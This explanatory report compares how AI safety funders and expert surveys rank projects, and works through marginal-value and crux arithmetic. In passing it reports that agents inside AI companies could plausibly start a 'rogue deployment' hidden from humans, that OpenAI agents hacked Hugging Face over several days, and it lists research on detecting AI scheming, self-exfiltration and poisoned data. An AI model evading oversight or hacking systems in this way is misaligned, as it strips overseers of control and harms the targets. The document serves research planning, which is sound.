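# Beliefs that drive disagreement over which AI safety projects to put first

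## Background: ranking AI safety projects over a two-year horizon

AI safety is the field of research, policy and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Much of this work concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The feared outcomes include AI systems escaping human control and small groups using AI to seize power. People in the field broadly agree that these dangers deserve work but disagree about which work should come first.

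The question has become more urgent during 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, studied internal data from the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, which now helps Anthropic's researchers build the next models but cannot yet do the most important parts of that work alone. The estimate may hold only for well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), so outsiders have to take much of the analysis on trust. In September,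 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, but President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not.

### Why the order matters

Money for AI safety is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). The best guesses for the eleven funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, up from roughly $550 million for 2025, though some money is counted twice.

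The number of people is small by comparison. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. One person estimated these figures from team pages and LinkedIn profiles, and readers thought they were too low, especially for the big companies. Even so, Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

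People who can give the money away well are even scarcer. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, according to its spring 2026 hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Without that hire, the money usually goes unspent for another year. So a low-ranked project is often delayed rather than refused, and if transformative AI is only a few years away, a year's delay uses up much of the time available.

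### The families of project

Proposals fall into eight broad families, with some overlap.

Technical research includes work on aligning AI systems, which means making them pursue the aims their developers or users intend, even in situations they never met in training. The largest recent investment in this work is Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026. The group wants to use AI to speed up rigorous alignment research, or else find out why alignment is hard. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million of the grant is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) put the total at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit.

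Evaluation and monitoring means testing models' capabilities and watching their behavior. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge.

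Security work protects AI systems from thieves and saboteurs. A typical project would secure a developer's data centres well enough that even a foreign intelligence service could not copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* groups such physical and engineering safeguards with technical limits on the models themselves.

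A fourth family of projects involves doing safety work at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, or checking their work from outside. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model gave little evidence about the overall risk.

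Two families of projects, national policy and international agreements, depend on governments. In national policy, Center for AI Policy's *The Elite Eight* (2025) proposed that the United States require independent experts to test every new model above a capability threshold before its release. International agreements would bind several countries, and each would want proof that the others were complying. One project is therefore to develop technology that can verify compliance. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* lists this among dozens of projects that somebody still needs to start.

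Public advocacy aims to influence voters and, through them, politicians. Pause AI, a campaign group that had about 20 full-time workers in 2025, campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. Crisis preparedness covers the plans, drills and emergency teams for a serious incident. When OpenAI agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research helped to investigate. A preparedness project would establish, before the next such incident, who investigates and who may order a shutdown.

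### Importance, tractability, neglectedness and marginal value

Three concepts dominate the way funders in this field compare problems. Holden Karnofsky developed the scheme around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Coefficient Giving, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a mathematical form in late 2014, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. The careers-advice group 80,000 Hours uses that mathematical form in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, with slightly different names:

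- Importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem.
- Tractability is the share of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the effort now going into it.
- Neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already gets. The less it gets, the more neglected it is.

Together they give an estimate of marginal value, the good done by the next dollar or the next worker:

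good done per extra dollar ≈ importance × tractability ÷ dollars already going in

Marginal value can differ greatly from the average value of everything spent so far, and additional resources can do more good on a lesser problem than on a greater one. The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Good from a full solution | Yearly spending now | Share solved by doubling it | Good per extra $1 million |
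|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 100 units | $1 billion | 5% | 0.005 units |
| Tools to verify a treaty | 10 units | $10 million | 10% | 0.1 units |

Doubling the alignment budget costs $1 billion and produces 5 units of good, while doubling the verification budget costs $10 million and produces 1 unit. The next $1 million therefore does about twenty times as much good in verification, even though alignment is ten times as important.

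Verification would lose its lead over alignment as its budget grew. 80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish roughly logarithmically, so that each doubling of the budget solves about the same share of the problem. On that assumption, an extra million dollars would do as much good in alignment as in verification once verification receives $200 million a year, and more good in alignment after that. Such a ranking holds only for current budgets, and AI safety budgets have been doubling or tripling every year.

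Wiblin (2017), in *In some cases, if a problem is harder humanity should invest more in it*, imagined two people who disagree about how hard it is to prevent some risk. The optimist thinks each extra worker is ten times as useful as the pessimist does, but expects extra workers to stop being useful after about a hundred recruits. The pessimist thinks humanity should invest some 10,000 times as much in total as the optimist does. Both views are consistent, so someone can believe that alignment deserves a vast effort and still send the next researcher elsewhere.

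The three concepts were also designed for comparing whole problems, but the task here is to compare projects. Linsefors (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, pointed out that a crowded problem may contain neglected solutions. For example, climate change gets plenty of attention, but only a few organisations work on preserving rainforests. AI safety has similar gaps. In the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the entries for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) add up to about 120 full-time workers, those for advocacy to about 80 and those for AI security to about 20. The security figure leaves out the companies' own security staff, so it probably understates how many people work in that area. As 80,000 Hours warns, a narrow, well-chosen problem nearly always beats a broad one, so it is unfair to compare a single promising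 treaty tool with "technical research" as a whole.

Marginal value also explains why funders turn down work they like. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's hiring post named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. The reply was that a group may well have good uses for more money that still fall below the funder's bar "on the current margin".

### Three readings of "the next two years"

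Experts who pick the best projects for the next two years, as 48 did for MxSchons' *The 2025 Peregrine Report* (2025), may have any of three things in mind:

1. The benefits must arrive within two years.
2. The work must happen within two years, but the benefits may come much later.
3. The work must be complete before transformative AI arrives, whenever that is.

One of Coefficient Giving's recent grants provides an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman found an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety. On the first reading, the grant ranks low because the institute has to hire, persuade people to change subject and then wait for results, and little of that will have paid off by the end of 2028. On the second reading, it could rank near the top, because an institute that opens now has more years to grow than one that opens later. Coefficient Giving argues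 more generally that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need calendar time to expand.

On the third reading, the institute's rank depends on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows. The institute is probably too late if that happens in 2028, but will have a decade of results to offer if it happens in 2040. The 2028 case is less certain than it would have been a few years ago, because AI can now do part of the theoretical work, which Resolution's whole plan relies on, and a new institute might produce results faster than its predecessors did. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic has nearly the opposite profile. It does well on the first reading and, for any plausible date, on the third, but its findings will become outdated as new models replace the ones it covered.

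Coefficient Giving deals with the uncertainty by splitting its staff. One team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other teams divide the work by theme and plan for a range of possible arrival dates.

### Worldviews and cruxes

Two people can accept all these definitions and still rank the projects differently, because they estimate the numbers from different worldviews. A worldview is a connected set of beliefs about how AI development will go and how people and institutions will respond.

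For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found that they disagreed about both the main risks and the field's mistakes. Seven accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or the slow decay of human institutions. When asked about the field's mistakes, some said it had neglected policy for too long, others that it had called for an unhelpful pause, and others that it had supported the leading AI companies. The sample was small and unrepresentative. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose views several interviewees criticised, was available to take part, so the real spread of opinion was probably wider.

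The beliefs in a worldview are connected, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible for a given ranking. The responsible belief is called a crux, meaning a belief that would change the person's conclusion if it changed. The term comes from "double crux", a discussion method that the Center for Applied Rationality taught at its workshops. Sabien's *Double Crux* gives the example of someone who favours school dress codes because they reduce distraction and soften class differences. If that person learned that dress codes do neither, they might drop the idea or discover another reason they hadn't stated. A double crux is a belief that two people dispute and that could change either one's mind about the original question. Finding one may not settle the question immediately, but the two people then agree on what would follow if the belief were true, and they know what evidence to look for.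 Sabien describes the method as tentative and not formally studied, but the idea of a crux is useful whether or not the method works.

Five beliefs are the main candidates in AI safety:

- how soon transformative AI will arrive
- how hard alignment is
- whether frontier developers can be trusted as partners
- how far national and international governance can succeed
- whether a catastrophe would come suddenly or gradually

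People argue about all five beliefs, but a belief is a crux only if changing it would change which project someone prefers. Suppose one funder expects transformative AI in 2028 and prefers outside evaluations, while another expects it in 2040 and prefers the mathematicians' institute. If each would switch projects after accepting the other's date, timelines are their double crux. If the first funder would choose evaluations even for 2040, because they doubt that mathematics can solve alignment at all, then agreeing on a date would not change that funder's choice.

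## What published rankings favour and where they differ

Several groups have asked experts which AI safety work should come first, and the answers seem to conflict. Technical researchers surveyed in early 2025 favoured tests of what AI models can do. A year later, leaders of the field at an invitation-only summit favoured advocacy and policy, and ranked technical research tenth out of 14 options. The two groups answered different questions, so some of the conflict may come from the wording, the options listed or the people chosen.

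### Ideas without a budget

The Peregrine Report asked its 48 experts the most open question. MxSchons, who led most of the interviews, asked them to imagine they had unlimited money and could hire anyone in the world, and then to name the interventions that would do the most over the next two years, enough to make them feel that humanity was "on track". The experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office, METR, the research institute RAND and several AI safety institutes, among other places.

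The project produced 208 proposals in eight domains, a little over four per expert. MxSchons presents them as an unranked list. The project began as preparation for a retreat held by the group Halcyon Futures, where senior participants "stress-tested and prioritized proposals", but MxSchons does not give the order they reached.

A count of the most popular proposals would be a weak guide for funders, because the question sets aside the limits on resources that make ranking necessary. An expert who takes it literally might name a hardened data centre that costs billions of dollars. That answer wouldn't help a funder with $10 million choose between a crisis drill and a new testing team. The exercise is better suited to finding ideas, and MxSchons was most surprised by how many there were.

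### What $10 million could buy in technical research

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, put a price on the question. They ran the survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, between December 2024 and March 2025. It covered 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI. The 53 respondents chose the broad categories they knew about and then rated areas within them. For each area, they marked on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements:

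- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of additional money over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The researchers then combined the average answers into a score with a maximum of 25:

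promise = importance × tractability

The ten highest scores were as follows, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for scheming, deceit, persuasion and a model's awareness of its own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
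| 4 | Monitoring and overseeing AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring and testing groups of interacting agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of systems with many agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Estimating the cyber threat from advanced models | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
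| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

The researchers count six of these ten areas as being about evaluating dangerous capabilities. The three lowest-ranked areas were mathematical theories of how neural networks learn. Formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a safety specification, came 54th of the 76 areas with enough ratings to score. Respondents rated it before AI could do much of the theoretical work, and the two-year window counts against any research that pays off slowly.

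The exact order means very little because each area received about five assessments on average. The top area's perfect score for importance came from three people, and if one of them had answered "agree" rather than "strongly agree", the area would have dropped to third. The general preference for evaluation has better support. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, the most for any area, and their ratings also agreed the most closely.

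The scores are also a poor measure of how much better one area is than another. Respondents gave their degree of agreement rather than an estimate of how much good the work would do. Under the formula, no area can score more than 25 times as high as another, so a respondent who believes one project would do a thousand times as much good as the next could not express that.

O'Brien and colleagues also looked for areas that respondents thought important but not tractable at this price. Their summary mentions eight such areas, while their table has nine:

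- controlling who and what can access a model
- securing the supply chain of hardware and software
- understanding how language models reason internally
- preventing a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems
- protecting model weights and the keys that encrypt them
- confidential computing, which keeps data and weights secret even while a chip is using them
- detecting tampered models and poisoned training data
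- eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when it has reasons not to
- iterated distillation and amplification, a method in which weaker AIs help to train stronger ones

The summary describes the eight items it counts as either security engineering or attempts to understand models deeply. The last item on the list fits neither description, which is probably why the summary and the list have different counts.

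Six of the nine concern security, and the verdict on them applies to spending of $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger security programmes lasting two to five years. Funders can now pay for these, since Resolution's grant of up to $160 million is sixteen times the sum in the survey. Respondents also seemed to disagree strongly about some security work, but this is uncertain because so few people rated it. Data-centre security had the third-highest variance of any area, but only seven people rated its importance. Their ratings had an average of 4.14 and a variance of 2.14, which is possible only if one person strongly disagreed or two people disagreed, and all the others agreed or strongly agreed.

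### What leaders of the field wanted more of

The Summit on Existential Security is a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders of groups working on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed the attendees, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The median respondent gave a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, though answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

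The organisers asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin". Answers could range from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting power, had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more for it. Work on "better futures", which concerns how well things go if humanity survives, averaged +0.51. AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain control, averaged −0.14, almost entirely because of respondents who expect human-level AI relatively late.

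Respondents then picked up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy (putting pressure on companies), and relations between China and the United States. Only 15%, or about nine of the 58 people who answered, chose technical AI safety research.

Respondents gave some of their reasons in written comments. One wanted to prepare a strong response to a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable incident, because doing so early could greatly affect what happens afterwards. Another would have made a slowdown or pause its own category and given it "much more", because the alternatives looked so fragile. A third thought politicians and the public would find human takeover easier to understand than other AI risks.

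In their memos for the event, attendees broadly agreed that current evaluation practices are necessary but insufficient, and that companies' voluntary commitments need independent oversight. Many also thought the field lacked talent more than money.

### Ranking dangers instead of projects

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger panel of 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The panel ranked 24 risks rather than projects, though readers could easily confuse the two.

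For each risk, experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible like democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual.

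Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks all had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. Power centralisation followed at 3.47, and false information was also in the top five. The chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for power centralisation and 16.6% for competition. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the risks in this group are nearly tied.

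The experts also estimated the risks if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality. The last two were not in the original top five. Competition, which had tied for first place on severity, fell to 10% or below.

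For someone choosing projects, the gap between the two scenarios is more useful than the severity ranking because it suggests how much people can do about each risk. But it reflects the effect of a whole package of measures, at an unspecified cost. Panel members could fully agree on how dangerous AI-designed weapons are and still disagree about whether to fund work on model tests, a law on DNA orders or a treaty.

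Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Applied to AI safety funding, that rule would often misdirect money because, as the invented example of treaty verification showed, an extra dollar can do more good on a less important problem.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, calls for stronger safeguards, enforceable rules and international coordination. These recommendations are based partly on a separate set of answers, in which the experts held governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for the risks, and users and the public most vulnerable to them. The researchers infer from this that voluntary action by developers will not be enough. That may be right, but the experts never compared a regulation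 with a research programme.

### The results side by side

In a survey conducted in 2024, before the current generation of AI agents, 76 experts in AI safety and in areas such as critical infrastructure and democratic processes judged 27 measures against large-scale risks from AI. They favoured incident reporting combined with the sharing of security information, outside audits of models before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts supported each one in all four of the risk areas they considered. Some of these measures now exist, at least in part. For example, METR examines internal models at four frontier developers.

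| | Who answered | What they judged | What came out on top | What came low or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation survey | 76 experts, 2024 | 27 safety measures | Incident reporting, outside audits, risk assessments | Public advocacy was not among the favourites |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 mainly technical experts, early 2025 | 105 areas of technical research | Forecasting and testing dangerous capabilities, monitoring agents | Deep-learning theory came last; policy and advocacy were missing |
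| MxSchons | 48 experts, 2025 | Their own ideas, with unlimited resources | 208 proposals, in no order | No order |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | 24 risks | Dangerous capabilities, competition, weapons and cyberattacks | Projects were missing |
| Summit survey | 59 attendees, February 2026 | Risk categories and 14 sub-fields | Human takeover; advocacy and policy | Technical research came tenth |

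The rankings conflict most obviously over whether to favour technical evaluation or efforts to influence governments, companies and voters. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders with less than $10 million pay for independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI, and test environments for groups of agents. A funder who followed the Summit respondents would look first at advocacy and policy organisations.

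The rankings also differ on which danger needs more attention. The technical experts ranked tests for deception and scheming third, which mostly serve to catch misaligned AI. The Summit respondents wanted slightly less work on misaligned AI and much more on people who might use AI to seize power. Saeri's panel rated dangerous capabilities and power centralisation within 0.02 points of each other, so its ratings do not resolve this disagreement.

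Opinions about whether AI safety lacks money or talent differ less than they seem to. Of the 31 O'Brien respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. A year later, the Summit attendees thought talent itself was in short supply. Funding for AI safety has grown so quickly that both groups may have been right when they answered.

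### Different menus

The experts in O'Brien's survey could not have put advocacy first, because the researchers left out governance and policy to study technical work in detail. The results show which technical research those experts preferred, but not whether they would have chosen a campaign or a law instead.

At the Summit, by contrast, technical AI safety research was a single option that covered most of the 105 areas in the other survey, from monitoring AI agents to the theory of neural networks. An attendee who thought that agent monitoring was the best project in the whole field, but that most other technical research already had enough money, would have had good reason not to vote for technical research as a whole. A low rank for the field is therefore weak evidence of how people rated the best projects within it.

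Evaluation and policy also overlap. The outside audits that the experts favoured in 2024 need people who can test a model, and probably a law or contract that gives those people access. Someone who wants mandatory audits would count as a supporter of evaluation in a survey of technical research and as a supporter of policy at the Summit.

O'Brien's results also leave out 29 of the 105 areas, including everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, because too few people rated them. The omitted areas include methods for reducing the concentration of power through AI, the closest technical equivalent to the Summit's favourite cause. They also include tests of how far AI can automate AI research, which METR's study of Anthropic has since made central to the debate. Their absence reflects the respondents' specialities and doesn't show that experts thought them unimportant.

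Moral values also affect which projects a ranking considers. In *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, Dickens proposes that advocates persuade developers to test for friendliness to animals when refining their models, and estimates that animal-inclusive work receives less than 5% of AI safety resources. Saeri's panel could hardly have rated the neglect of animals as severe, because its scale of harm did not directly include animals.

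### Two meanings of "on the margin"

One reader of the Summit results pointed out that attendees could have understood the question about resources in two ways. Some may have treated the total budget as fixed, so that giving more to one cause meant giving less to others. Others may have imagined a growing budget and considered which causes should grow.

The two readings can produce opposite answers from the same opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field spends $1 billion this year, including $600 million on preventing AI takeover. Next year it will have $2 billion, and a respondent thinks $900 million of that should go to preventing takeover. That is 50% more money but a drop from 60% of the budget to 45%, so the respondent could truthfully answer either "more" or "less".

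The difference matters because the largest funders' combined spending may triple in 2026, and because an average of −0.14 is so close to zero that a few such respondents could change its sign. The high averages for human takeover and better futures also suggest that many people had growth in mind, unless they wanted deep cuts to other causes on the list. One respondent wrote that all the issues deserved much more support and that the answers marked only the most neglected. Someone who answered this way could score AI takeover low and still think it the greatest danger.

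In the question about sub-fields, respondents had at most three votes, so an option that everybody ranked fourth would have received none. Technical research's 15% shows that few respondents put it among their top three, but the others may still have thought it a good use of money.

O'Brien's survey is clearer, since it specified a sum and a period. But respondents rated each research area as if it had its own $10 million, so they could have given every area full marks. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. They did not have to weigh areas against each other, as a funder with a single $10 million grant would.

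### Who answered, and what the critics said

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people, whom they found mainly by looking up who wrote important papers in each research area. About a tenth responded, and many of them were therefore judging areas in which they had published. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether people favoured their own subjects. However, specialists did not always rate their own areas highly. Those who rated feature and circuit analysis, a central part of interpretability, gave it only 3.43 for importance and disagreed widely.

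Roughly half of O'Brien's respondents who described their background worked in universities, and only one worked mainly for a government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* instead surveyed 111 national security professionals, including current and former officials, military officers and specialists in cyber and nuclear policy. Few such people took part in O'Brien's survey, although they would have to carry out much of the policy work that the Summit attendees wanted.

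The Summit's sample attracted the sharpest criticism. One critic, commenting under the published results, argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the outlook of one social cluster, centred on effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Prominent members had also written memos urging more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put these on the reading list. If attendees read these memos before taking the survey, its most striking result might partly reflect the memos' influence.

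An organiser agreed that the group was selected, since the event was about existential risk. The organiser also confirmed that the agenda had included talks on human takeover, that some of the most popular memos had stressed it, and that some people had answered after reading them. However, the organisers had soon begun to order the memos by attendees' votes, and many attendees had probably thought about these questions long before. The organiser believed that many had answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but did not have complete data. Without the date of each response, outsiders cannot tell how much the agenda and memos influenced the answers.

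Another commenter thought the reply had missed the point, because several other groups also care about existential risk: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's circle, Pause AI's supporters, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of safety, and Anthropic's circle. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented. The commenter also objected to calling everyone at such a large gathering a leader, and suggested checking instead whether each group's strongest critics of the consensus had been invited.

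The gaps in the sample may not all have skewed the results toward the same projects. More supporters of Pause AI would probably have strengthened the vote for advocacy, while more academic machine-learning researchers might have raised technical research above tenth place. O'Brien's respondents are the closest available guide to those academics' choices, but nobody has asked them to compare an evaluation team with a policy campaign.

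## When a disputed belief changes a ranking

The surveys recorded which projects experts prefer, but mostly not the beliefs behind those preferences. To find out whether a belief is responsible for a ranking, one has to calculate how far the belief would need to change before two projects swapped places.

A project's expected value is a sum over scenarios:

value of a project = sum of (probability of each scenario × good the project does in that scenario)

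Of two projects, the one with the higher sum is better. If the sums are equal at some probability, that probability is the switching point, and crossing it reverses the ranking. A belief is a crux between two projects only if the switching point falls within the range of probabilities that people dispute.

### Finding the switching point

Suppose a funder can pay either for fast safety work inside frontier developers or for training new researchers. The invented figures below show how much good each project does, in arbitrary units.

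| | Transformative AI comes soon | Transformative AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast safety work | 4 | 1 |
| Training researchers | 1 | 3 |

If p is the probability of "soon", the two values are:

fast safety work = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

training researchers = 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

They are equal when 1 + 3p = 3 − 2p, so p = 2/5, or 40%. More generally, if project A is better in the "soon" scenario and project B in the "late" one:

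switching point = B's lead if late ÷ (A's lead if soon + B's lead if late)

Here that is 2 ÷ (3 + 2), which is again 40%.

| Probability of "soon" | Fast safety work | Training researchers | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.30 | 2.80 | Training |
| 35% | 2.05 | 2.30 | Training |
| 45% | 2.35 | 2.10 | Fast safety work |

People at 10% and 35% agree on the order, even though they are further apart than people at 35% and 45%, who disagree. However, little is at stake in that disagreement. The person at 45% estimates that choosing training would lose 0.25 units out of 2.35, about a tenth. The person at 10% thinks choosing fast safety work would lose more than half the available good.

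Some pairs of projects have no switching point. If fast safety work were worth 3.5 units in the "late" scenario, for example, it would rank above training whenever transformative AI arrived, so beliefs about timelines would not affect the order.

The example also assumes that everyone accepts the figures in the first table. If training were worth 2 units in the "late" scenario instead of 3, the switching point would fall to 25%, and the people at 10% and 35% would now disagree. So two people with the same timelines can still rank the projects differently, and a full calculation has to vary several beliefs at once.

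### Disagreements that leave the order alone

Some beliefs affect how much to spend on AI safety but not how to divide the money. Suppose both projects do good only if AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe, and the values in the table assume it would. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should multiply both values by 0.2, and someone who puts it at 0.12% should multiply both by 0.0012. Both people still rank the projects in the same order. But if a malaria charity could do 0.1 units of good with the same money, only the person at 0.12% should give to the charity.

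A question can also be worth researching when it is nobody's crux. The value of information is the expected good from choosing after learning the answer, minus the expected good from choosing now. The person at 35% would choose training now, for 2.3 units. If that person could first learn for certain when transformative AI will arrive, there would be a 35% chance of choosing fast safety work for 4 units and a 65% chance of choosing training for 3:

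0.35 × 4 + 0.65 × 3 = 3.35

The answer is therefore worth 1.05 units, compared with 0.3 units for the person at 10%. The two agree on the order, so timelines are not a crux between them, but both would benefit from knowing the date.

Real research gives imperfect evidence, which has value only if it could change the choice. A study with an equal chance of moving the first person's estimate from 35% to 60% or to 10% is worth 0.5 units, because the better project would be worth 2.8 units after either result. A study that could only move the second person's estimate from 10% to 5% or 20% is worth nothing for this choice, because training still ranks first at both. Even a crux may not be worth researching if the answer would arrive after the funder had spent the money.

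### Looking for cruxes about risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find evidence that would bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran it for eight weeks in spring 2023. The 11 sceptics included nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The 11 participants concerned about AI risk were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

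The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small change came from outside the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited governments' new interest in AI.

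The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers scored each question in two ways:

- Value of information: how much a person should expect the answer to change their own estimate of the risk. This measures changes in belief, whereas the calculation above measured gains from a better choice.
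- Value of discrimination: how much two people should expect the answer to narrow the gap between them.

Both scores weight each answer by its probability, so an event that would alarm everyone but that nobody expects scores low. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a "red flag" instead of a crux.

The question that narrowed the gap most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, answered as follows.

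| | Blake's estimate of the risk | Yael's estimate of the risk | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22% chance of a yes. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap after the answer at 21.48 points, about 5% smaller than before. Weighting the gaps in the table gives 21.7 points, an even smaller reduction. All of the narrowing comes from the chance of a no, which would reassure Yael, since a yes would widen the gap. METR found in 2026 that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment inside a company, but this doesn't count as a yes because the question requires them to evade deactivation in the wild.

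The low scores follow partly from arithmetic. A consistent sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. The organisers also asked about events one at a time, so several surprises together might close more of the gap. The forecasts were also unstable. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk, supposing AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, it was 17%.

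The two groups also found different questions informative about the risk. Both gave a 5% chance that researchers would find a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment by 2030. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median risk estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. The groups disagreed far more about whether, by 2030, the United States would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, with medians of 80% for the concerned and 10% for the sceptics. Yet the median member of each group thought the answer would not change their estimate of the risk.

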